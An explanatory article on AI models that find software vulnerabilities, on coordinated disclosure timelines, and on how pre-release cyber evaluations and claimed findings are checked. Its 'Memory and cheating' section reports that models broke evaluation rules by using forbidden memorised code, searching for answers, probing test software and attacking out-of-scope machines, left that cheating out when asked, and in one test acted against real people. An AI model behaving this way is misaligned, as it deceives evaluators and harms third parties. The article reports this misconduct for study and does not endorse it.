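# AI discovery of software vulnerabilities and disclosure before model release

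## Software vulnerabilities, AI models that find them, and coordinated disclosure

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to break its security, for example to read private data, take over a machine or knock a service offline. People have searched for vulnerabilities for decades. Many who find one follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people responsible for the program privately, giving them time to fix the flaw, and publishing afterwards. Since 2024, people have also used AI models to search for vulnerabilities. The best models now find serious flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other widely used software. The companies that develop them have to decide what to tell the makers of that software, and when, before the models become widely available.

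### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. The CVE Program, which keeps the public international list of known vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a system. A login page that accepts an empty password meets this definition, but a menu that displays the wrong date does not. The proportion of bugs that are vulnerabilities varies with the software and the search method. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) report in *OSS-Fuzz* that a Google testing service for open-source software found more than 1,000 bugs in its first five months, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities.

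A harmless mistake can also become dangerous when the code around it changes. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, contained a mistake from 2003 that became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Testing then missed it for another 16 years, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report from the AI company Anthropic (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

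An exploit is a working demonstration or tool that uses a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be easy or very hard. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into an exploit.

Most organisations rank vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each a severity score from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score below 4 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a US government page, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", though people often read the scores that way. The database scores only the innate characteristics of a flaw, leaving out later events, such as a wave of attacks, and the damage to a particular organisation. Where a maintainer (the person, project or company responsible for fixing the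 software) withholds details, the database scores them as the worst case, so a flaw published with no details gets a 10.

A CVE record is an entry in the CVE Program's list. Each vulnerability has one record and one number, so that people in different organisations know they are discussing the same issue, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. Software companies, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams issue the numbers. A flaw in shared code gets a single record however many products contain that code. A flaw can have a record before it has a fix. Issuers number only flaws that are public or that they expect to become public, so a count of records doesn't show how many flaws finders are holding privately.

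### Finding flaws before language models

The oldest method is human audit, in which a skilled person reads the code and works out what an attacker could do with it. Audits can catch subtle mistakes, but they are slow and few people can do them well.

Fuzzing automates part of the search for vulnerabilities. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of unusual input, such as millions of randomly generated video files for FFmpeg, and checks for crashes. By May 2017, Google's fuzzing service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day. A crash is good evidence that something is wrong, but a fuzzer tests only the code its operators have set it up to reach, and someone still has to decide whether a given crash matters for security.

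Static analysis checks code without running it. Tools that do this trace the paths data might take through a program and flag any that could lead to a bug. To avoid missing real bugs, they also flag many paths that no run of the program could follow.

Those false alarms made human review the time-consuming step. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, examined 433 alarms from the Chinese technology company Tencent's in-house tool, covering three common types of bug in its advertising software. Only 105 were real, giving the tool a precision (the share of reported flaws that prove to be real) of 24%. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to inspect each alarm, or roughly 40 to 80 minutes of inspection for every real bug. Tencent also did a second review of the alarms that developers had dismissed. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in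 which well-known open-source analysers did worse and were wrong more than 95% of the time about one type of bug in large projects such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

Machines could already produce candidate flaws in bulk. Human experts still had to sort, prove and repair them, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research. A finder who reports candidates without checking them leaves that work to the maintainer.

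### One disclosure from report to installation

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the usual roles in coordinated disclosure. The finder discovers the flaw and generally reports it. The maintainer fixes it. The user, who may be a phone owner or a hospital's IT department, has to install the fix. A coordinator acts as a go-between, which is useful when many companies share the flawed code, when the finder and maintainer disagree, or when the maintainer does not answer.

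Suppose that a researcher finds a flaw in Larch, an invented open-source library that phone apps use to open photographs.

| Date | Day | Event | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 0 | Private report, with a test file that crashes Larch and a deadline of 2 June | Finder |
| 6 March | 2 | Acknowledgement | Maintainer |
| 11 March | 7 | Maintainer reproduces the crash, rates the flaw high and moves it up the queue | Maintainer |
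| 18 March | 14 | Two phone makers that ship copies of Larch learn of the flaw; everyone agrees to stay silent until 6 May | Coordinator |
| 22 April | 49 | Fix ready; finder confirms that it works | Maintainer and finder |
| 6 May | 63 | Release of the fixed version, with a short advisory and a CVE record | Maintainer and phone makers |
| 5 June | 93 | Publication of the full technical details | Finder |
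| May to November | 63 onwards | Installation | Users |

The agreement of 18 March is an embargo that lets the phone makers ship the fix on the same day as everyone else, so that the first release does not expose the others' customers. It also requires more people to keep the flaw secret, and CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every added party and every added week. Partly for that reason, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' products, by default does not share its reports with third parties.

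If the maintainer had never replied to the 4 March report, the finder could have asked a coordinator to step in before the June deadline. Anthropic's practice in 2026 has been to ask a coordinator after about 30 days without a reply.

Real cases can be faster or slower than this one. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists 2026 reports in which the maintainers of FreeType, a font library, fixed a flaw on the day they heard of it, and the chip designer Imagination took 101 days to fix one in its PowerVR graphics technology.

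A release protects users only once they install it. Earlier research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that in large organisations, a fix for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. The time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it, called the patch gap, is dangerous because attackers study fixes to learn what was broken.

### Why 90 days

The finder in the Larch case set a deadline 90 days after the report. This period, called the disclosure window, is a custom, not a law, and Google's Project Zero did much to establish it. The team tells each maintainer that the report will become public after 90 days if users have no fix by then (Google Project Zero, 2019). If a fix comes in time, the team publishes 30 days after the fix, which is why the details of Larch appear on 5 June. The team can extend the deadline by 14 days if the maintainer commits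 to shipping a fix in that time.

The argument against any disclosure deadline is that publishing an unfixed flaw exposes users to attack. For more than a decade, Google's researchers accepted that argument and let maintainers choose the date. Many fixes then took over six months, and some never came. Under Project Zero's deadline, only 95 of 2,131 reports had gone public without a fix by July 2025. Project Zero also argues that those few did little harm, because attackers would have had to do much more work to turn a typical report into a real attack. The record is impressive, but many of the team's reports go to companies with paid security staff, such as Apple, Samsung and Microsoft, so it is weaker evidence about a library that two volunteers maintain in their spare time.

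The custom rests on two assumptions, which Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) spells out. The first concerns rediscovery, the independent discovery of a flaw that someone else holds privately. If rediscovery is unlikely, a flaw will probably stay secret for three months, and waiting adds little risk for users. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others find about 5.7% of privately held, previously unknown vulnerabilities each year, or about 1.4% in 90 days if spread evenly. Project Zero has always been more concerned about rediscovery. The team says that attackers find or buy many of the same flaws as defenders, and gives this as a reason for having a deadline.

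The second assumption is that a vulnerability can be fixed only as fast as people can read the report and write, test and ship a repair. The 90-day window is meant as a demanding but fair allowance for that work. Anthropic now believes that neither assumption holds, and will shorten its own disclosure window from January 2027.

### From Big Sleep to GLM-5.3

The first public sign that language models might upset these arrangements came in October 2024, when Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero built with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it had reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this to be the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of that kind in widely used software. The team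 also tried to find the flaw by fuzzing, but failed after 150 hours of processor time.

That comparison somewhat favors the agent because, as the team acknowledged, its fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries. The team thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for two years. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code into which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. Older accounts give 77% for the flaws found, because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws. The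 86% combines all seven teams' results, so it is not the score of any one system. Planted flaws are also an artificial test, but the systems found 18 real vulnerabilities as well, and the teams supplied patches for 11 of them.

Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025, agents had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. The subject became famous with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Four months later, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed the planned public release of its parameters for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

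### Closed, restricted and open-weight models

A developer's control over how people use a model depends on who holds its weights, the parameters that training produces. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through an interface it controls, so it can watch for misuse, block accounts, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on private machines and change them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that releasing the weights gives up those controls permanently, since users can remove the safeguards and share copies.

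Openness also helps defenders. They can run an open model without sending confidential code to another company, and no developer can refuse them. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help.

In a restricted release, a developer gives a model only to selected users, either before a public release or instead of one. Models with open or closed weights can be released this way. Mythos Preview had closed weights and a restricted release. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to chosen security partners first, with a date already set for opening the weights, and acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were open.

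A developer may have to decide what must happen before others can use a model that finds unfixed vulnerabilities, even if it did not train the model for that purpose. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, but Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not do so with Mythos Preview, whose skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. While a developer keeps such a model to itself, it can report what the model finds and wait for the fixes. Once the model is released, people who do not intend to report anything can search the same code.

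## Testing a model's ability to find vulnerabilities before release

Before a developer decides who may use a new model, it needs to know how good the model is at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI and Irregular, a private security company, run others, sometimes before release and sometimes just after. The government testers usually switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse to help with hacking, so their scores show what the model could do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards. An ordinary user would get less help from it.

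Nearly all of these tests measure some kind of hacking skill, but few measure the ability to find unknown flaws in real source code, the ability that matters most for disclosure.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a piece of secret text (the flag) in a small computer system that has a weakness. The model has to find and exploit the weakness to read the flag. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels, with the hardest meant for experts. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested a few weeks later, did better than Mythos Preview on a range of these tasks.

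These tasks are easy to mark and repeat, but each one tests a single skill on a target the tester knows is breakable. Unlike someone searching a real library, the model starts with the information that there is something to find and gets a clear signal when it has found it.

AISI also uses short tasks to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would multiply by 2.8 at the slower rate and by 5.9 at the faster one.

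Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but AISI can't say by how much because the test had too few tasks that were hard enough for them. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. They did this even though AISI limited them to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per task and used a simple harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and checks. With no token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length at all.

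The human times are also rough, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Still, the trend up to Mythos Preview looks fairly solid. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and results from METR, a research non-profit that tests models on software engineering, imply a similar 4.2 months.

### Benchmarks built from known flaws

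CyberGym and ExploitBench test models on flaws from real software. CyberGym gives a model a project's source code from before a fix and a description of the flaw, and asks for an input that triggers it. The tester can check the answer by running the input on the old and fixed versions, since it should crash only the old one. The model therefore only has to reproduce a flaw that someone else has already found and described. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a commentary on that model's scores, makes the same objection and adds that CyberGym's creators got 759 crashes, which manual checking reduced to nine confirmed new flaws.

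Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit a known flaw. It uses 41 vulnerabilities from after 2023 in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. A model earns credit in stages, starting with reaching the faulty code, then making it crash, and ending with running arbitrary code on the target.

Partial credit lets a model get a respectable score without completing an exploit. In a joint assessment with AISI in July 2026, CAISI (2026) scored Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 32%, even though it reached the final stage on none of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws.

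Scores also depend on how the tester counts attempts. Z.ai ran each ExploitBench task on three revisions and credited its model with anything it achieved on any of them, according to the developer's page for *GLM-5.3*. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of reaching some stage on each revision, and the three results are independent. Averaging the results gives a score of about 30%, but counting a success on any revision gives about 66%, because the model fails only if it fails all three times. Counting this way is reasonable if the worry is an attacker who can keep trying, but the score is not comparable with one from a test that allowed one try.

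A deeper problem is that the fixes for known flaws are online, often with a full explanation, and a model may have read them in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Memory could explain much of that drop, but the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Either way, 39% is the better guide to what the model could do with a flaw that had just become public, which is the danger during the patch gap.

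### Simulated networks

Real attacks involve many steps on many machines. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses placed along a route from the first machine to the last. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

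Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the first range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It didn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part of that range, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle industrial systems.

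AISI soon received a checkpoint saved later from the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A pre-release test can therefore be out of date by the release if the developer ships a different checkpoint from the one tested. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. Axios reported GPT-5.5's first result as 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

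AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The cyber range had a deliberately built-in attack route, no defensive software and no one monitoring it. Setting off alarms also had no consequences for the models, whereas a real intruder who triggers one may lose access within minutes.

AISI answered these objections with harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it, followed many recommended security practices, and did not deliberately plant a route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had broken in without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded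 in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats to the result. Protective software ran on the machines, but no security team responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one group of Windows defences that worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the newest security updates. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. These conditions made the range easier or less realistic than AISI wanted. But all three models faced the same range, so the caveats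 don't explain why two of them always got in and the third never did.

Testing before release also does not ensure that defenders get the results before the model is available. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it within days, and AISI published its results on 1 December. The test came early enough to inform OpenAI's decision, but organisations that might have to defend themselves learned the result only after the launch.

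### Small samples, token limits and combined scores

Range runs are slow, so testers seldom do more than about ten with each model. So few runs give only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate, meaning the share it would complete over thousands of runs of the same test.

Take Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones, 3 successes in 10. The obvious estimate of the true rate is 30%, but many other rates could have produced the same result. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in 10 is C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. Adding up the relevant terms gives two limits:

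- If p were 6.7%, the model would succeed three or more times only 2.5% of the time.
- If p were 65.2%, it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time.

The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 6.7% to 65.2%. A true rate outside this range would make the observed result even less likely than a rate at either limit would. An attacker would need about 15 attempts on average to succeed once at the lower limit, and one or two at the upper limit.

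The same calculation for other results gives these intervals:

| Model and range | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview (first checkpoint), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview (later checkpoint), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

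The improvement from 3 successes to 6 could be luck. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The counts of complete runs don't even establish that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. The average number of steps is better evidence because it also includes the failed runs. The result on Cooling Tower, which only the later checkpoint finished, is also better evidence. These intervals cover only the chance variation between repeated runs on a single range, not the differences between networks.

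CAISI compensates for small samples partly by pooling results from several benchmarks. Its method borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers, and estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). If the weaker model solves a task only 10% of the time, the stronger one solves it about 53% of the time.

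CAISI publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score, and the interval for Kimi K3 was wider than the others because its score came from ExploitBench alone. CAISI charted that score as overall cyber capability, although it measured only skill at developing exploits. Combined scores are convenient for spotting trends but are a poor basis for judging how a particular model will affect maintainers, who need to know which skills the score measures.

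AISI has found that raising the token limit changes both how capable a model appears and how fast models seem to improve. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates trends, up to 50 million on its harder capture-the-flag tasks, and 100 million on The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. In Zero Energy, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. A developer could therefore honestly report a low score that was mostly due to a low token limit.

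### Memory and cheating

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities that testers had added to open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find an added flaw by noticing what changed. This method doesn't work for a real unknown flaw, because the version the model remembers also contains the flaw.

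In some runs, memory gave the model an early clue, and in others it supported a finding the model had already made, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five successes were worthless. But no one can tell from the final score how many flaws the model would have found without memory. Cutting off the internet doesn't solve the problem, because the code is already in the model's parameters. Irregular has also seen closed models draw on memory.

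The rules of that test did not forbid using remembered code. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 from outputting code from memory, but the model repeatedly reproduced code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. A tester who checked only the answers would have counted those runs as successes.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how AISI used an automated monitor to look for runs in which a model went outside the task or broke the rules. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs. The rate ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked machines outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. The true rates may be higher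 because the monitor misses some cases.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. Models often omitted their cheating when AISI asked about it, and often omitted it from the reasoning they wrote while working. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a score. The institute believes that no successful cheat has got into its published results, but it can't rule out that it missed one. Reading transcripts also takes time, and evaluators have little of it when a release is days away.

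A realistic test should allow internet access because attackers have it, but access also lets a model look up answers or do real harm. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The new limits should make the tests safer, but will probably also make them less like a real attack.

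### Why a good network attacker may not be good at finding new flaws

Much of an attack on an ordinary network consists of finding and combining existing weaknesses, such as a reused password or a missing update. This takes planning, persistence and the ability to recover from mistakes. Searching source code for new flaws is different because the searcher has to work out how code that nobody suspects could go wrong, and the code may contain no serious flaw.

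Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges don't measure precision, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model's vulnerability reports would be worth reading. A model can get full marks on a range after trying fifty bad ideas, but if it searches source code the same way, a maintainer may have to read fifty false reports.

Attacking a cyber range takes some of the same skills as finding vulnerabilities. The Zero Energy range had no planted route, and AISI saw the successful models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. This is closer to vulnerability research than following a trail of known weaknesses. But the models' goal was still to take control of one network, by any route that worked.

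Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three separate sets of tests, covering short technical tasks, attacks with many stages, and open-ended searches for new vulnerabilities in real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once and averaged 59% on the longer attacks. In the searches for new flaws, it succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, and it solved none in the top category. These results show that success on short tasks is a poor predictor of success in finding new flaws. Because the three sets differ in difficulty, the percentages don't show which skill is the model's best. The model also scored higher on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are at most a rough guide.

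In the argument over whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. Those scores are good evidence that the two models are about equally skilled at attacking prepared targets, but they don't show whether GPT-5.5 would have found the same unknown flaws in the same software. Finding that out requires running the model on real code and checking what it reports.

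## Checking that a model's findings are real

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Nearly all of them were still secret because maintainers had not yet fixed them, so outsiders could judge the claim only by what Anthropic had counted and who had checked it.

### What each number counts

A model's search first produces candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability the model has produced, before anyone has checked it. A candidate becomes a validated finding if an outside reviewer or the maintainer confirms that it is real. The maintainer may then fix it, and it may receive a CVE record.

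Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard with running totals for its searches of open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* gives the rest.

| Count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
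|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic gives the share confirmed in November as 94.2%, or 6,009 of the 6,376 findings the firms had reviewed. Those 6,009 are only 16% of all candidates because the firms hadn't reviewed most of the rest.

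A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog shows how easy it is to use the wrong denominator. It calculates a true positive rate of about 17% for May by dividing 3,900 by 23,019. But the 3,900 is Anthropic's projection of how many findings would prove to be severe, while the 23,019 includes nearly 17,000 candidates that the model had rated medium or low. The calculation therefore treats real flaws of medium severity as false positives.

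The 94.2% figure also doesn't describe the reports maintainers receive. In April, Anthropic had contractors check every report before sending it, and Carlini and colleagues warned that the company might have to relax this rule. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) had gone to maintainers without review by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. According to the dashboard, these reports may contain false positives.

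The number of CVE records is a poor measure of the number of findings. In November the dashboard listed 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. One finding can have both, and a FreeBSD finding on the list has two CVE records. Maintainers also fix some flaws without publishing anything. A fix is better evidence that a finding is real, since a maintainer thought the problem was worth the work. But the lack of a fix proves little while most reports are still waiting.

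### How reviewers confirm a finding

Memory errors are the easiest flaws to confirm. Testers can run a program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues report that this tool separates real bugs from invented ones perfectly. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs found by its earlier model Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Many other flaws cause no crash. A program that lets someone in without checking a password may run normally, so a person has to decide whether it was supposed to do that.

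Mythos Preview does some of the checking itself. It runs the program to test possible vulnerabilities and writes a report with a demonstration. A second copy of the model then screens out trivial findings. Anthropic sends the remaining findings to one of six security firms, severe ones first. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes the report for the maintainer. The firms are separate companies, but Anthropic chose and hired them.

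The standard for a confirmed finding is fairly generous. It includes real bugs that were already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic reasonably explains that it only learns the maintainer's opinion after sending the report. But the confirmed share will be higher than the share that maintainers would call new vulnerabilities.

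Outsiders can't repeat the firms' work while the details are secret. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has partly responded with a public ledger of hashes, short codes computed from the text of each finding. Once a disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the text, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written the finding by the time it published the hash. This stops Anthropic from quietly rewriting a bad finding later, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is real.

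*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) is a September review of the ledger, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's confirmed share, then 91.4%. The withdrawn or duplicate count is weak evidence of false positives, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the text produces a new hash. Garrity's stronger objection is that the dashboard counted 421 fixed findings when the ledger showed 202, and that the totals for advisories didn't match either. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another.

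### Who decides that a flaw is severe

The April claim was about high- and critical-severity flaws, so it depended on the severity ratings being accurate as well as on the flaws being real. Anthropic's evidence at the time was 198 reports that its contractors had reviewed. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this held for the other findings, Mythos Preview had found over a thousand critical-severity flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

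The model's severity ratings were less accurate in a much larger sample that Anthropic published six weeks after the April one. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to the model, reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so 31% of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them. The April sample may have been unusual because Anthropic was sending its most severe findings to reviewers first.

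Maintainers seem to be stricter still. Garrity found that, of the findings in the ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Most of these findings have a published advisory, so they may not be typical. When a maintainer and a model disagree about severity, the maintainer's rating is usually the better one to use, because maintainers tend to know best how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

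### From candidates to severe flaws

Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 severe flaws in open-source software shows how much can depend on the choice of sample. The calculation has three steps:

1. The model produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
2. Reviewers assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 62.4% as both real and severe.
3. Anthropic applied the same rate to the whole group, and 62.4% of 6,202 is about 3,870.

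Anthropic doesn't describe the 1,752 findings as a random sample, and they may well not be one. If they were, chance alone would give this estimate a 95% range of about 3,750 to 4,000. But if reviewers took the findings rated critical first, for instance, the confirmed share would probably be too high, because a flaw downgraded from critical to high still counts as severe, while one downgraded from high to medium doesn't.

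The other 4,450 findings could therefore have a quite different success rate. Adding the 1,094 flaws already confirmed gives these totals:

| Share of the 4,450 unreviewed findings that prove severe | Total severe flaws |
|---|---|
| 62.4% (same as the reviewed sample) | 3,873 |
| 40% | 2,874 |
| 20% | 1,984 |
| 0% | 1,094 |

The figure of 3,900 is quite uncertain, but the claim of "thousands" would hold even if the unreviewed findings were much less reliable than the reviewed sample. The total reaches 2,000 if only about one in five of them is real and severe, a third of the rate in the reviewed sample. The difference between the May and November totals also shows that firms confirmed about 96% of the findings they reviewed in between, so the share of real bugs didn't fall as they worked through more of the list. However, that percentage doesn't measure severity, and it includes findings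 from other Claude models.

Reviewing more findings from the same part of the list would narrow the margin of error but not remove the bias. A better method would be to review a few hundred of the remaining findings, chosen at random, and publish how many proved to be severe.

The May sample provides even less evidence about candidates that the model rated medium or low, because reviewers had assessed only about 150 of the 16,817. It therefore doesn't support multiplying 23,019 by 90.8% and concluding that the model had found nearly 21,000 real vulnerabilities.

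### Results from companies that searched their own code

Some of the best evidence comes from companies that used Mythos Preview on their own software, since they could check each finding themselves and had to fix it. In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it had found while testing the model. VPNCentral reports that Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs.

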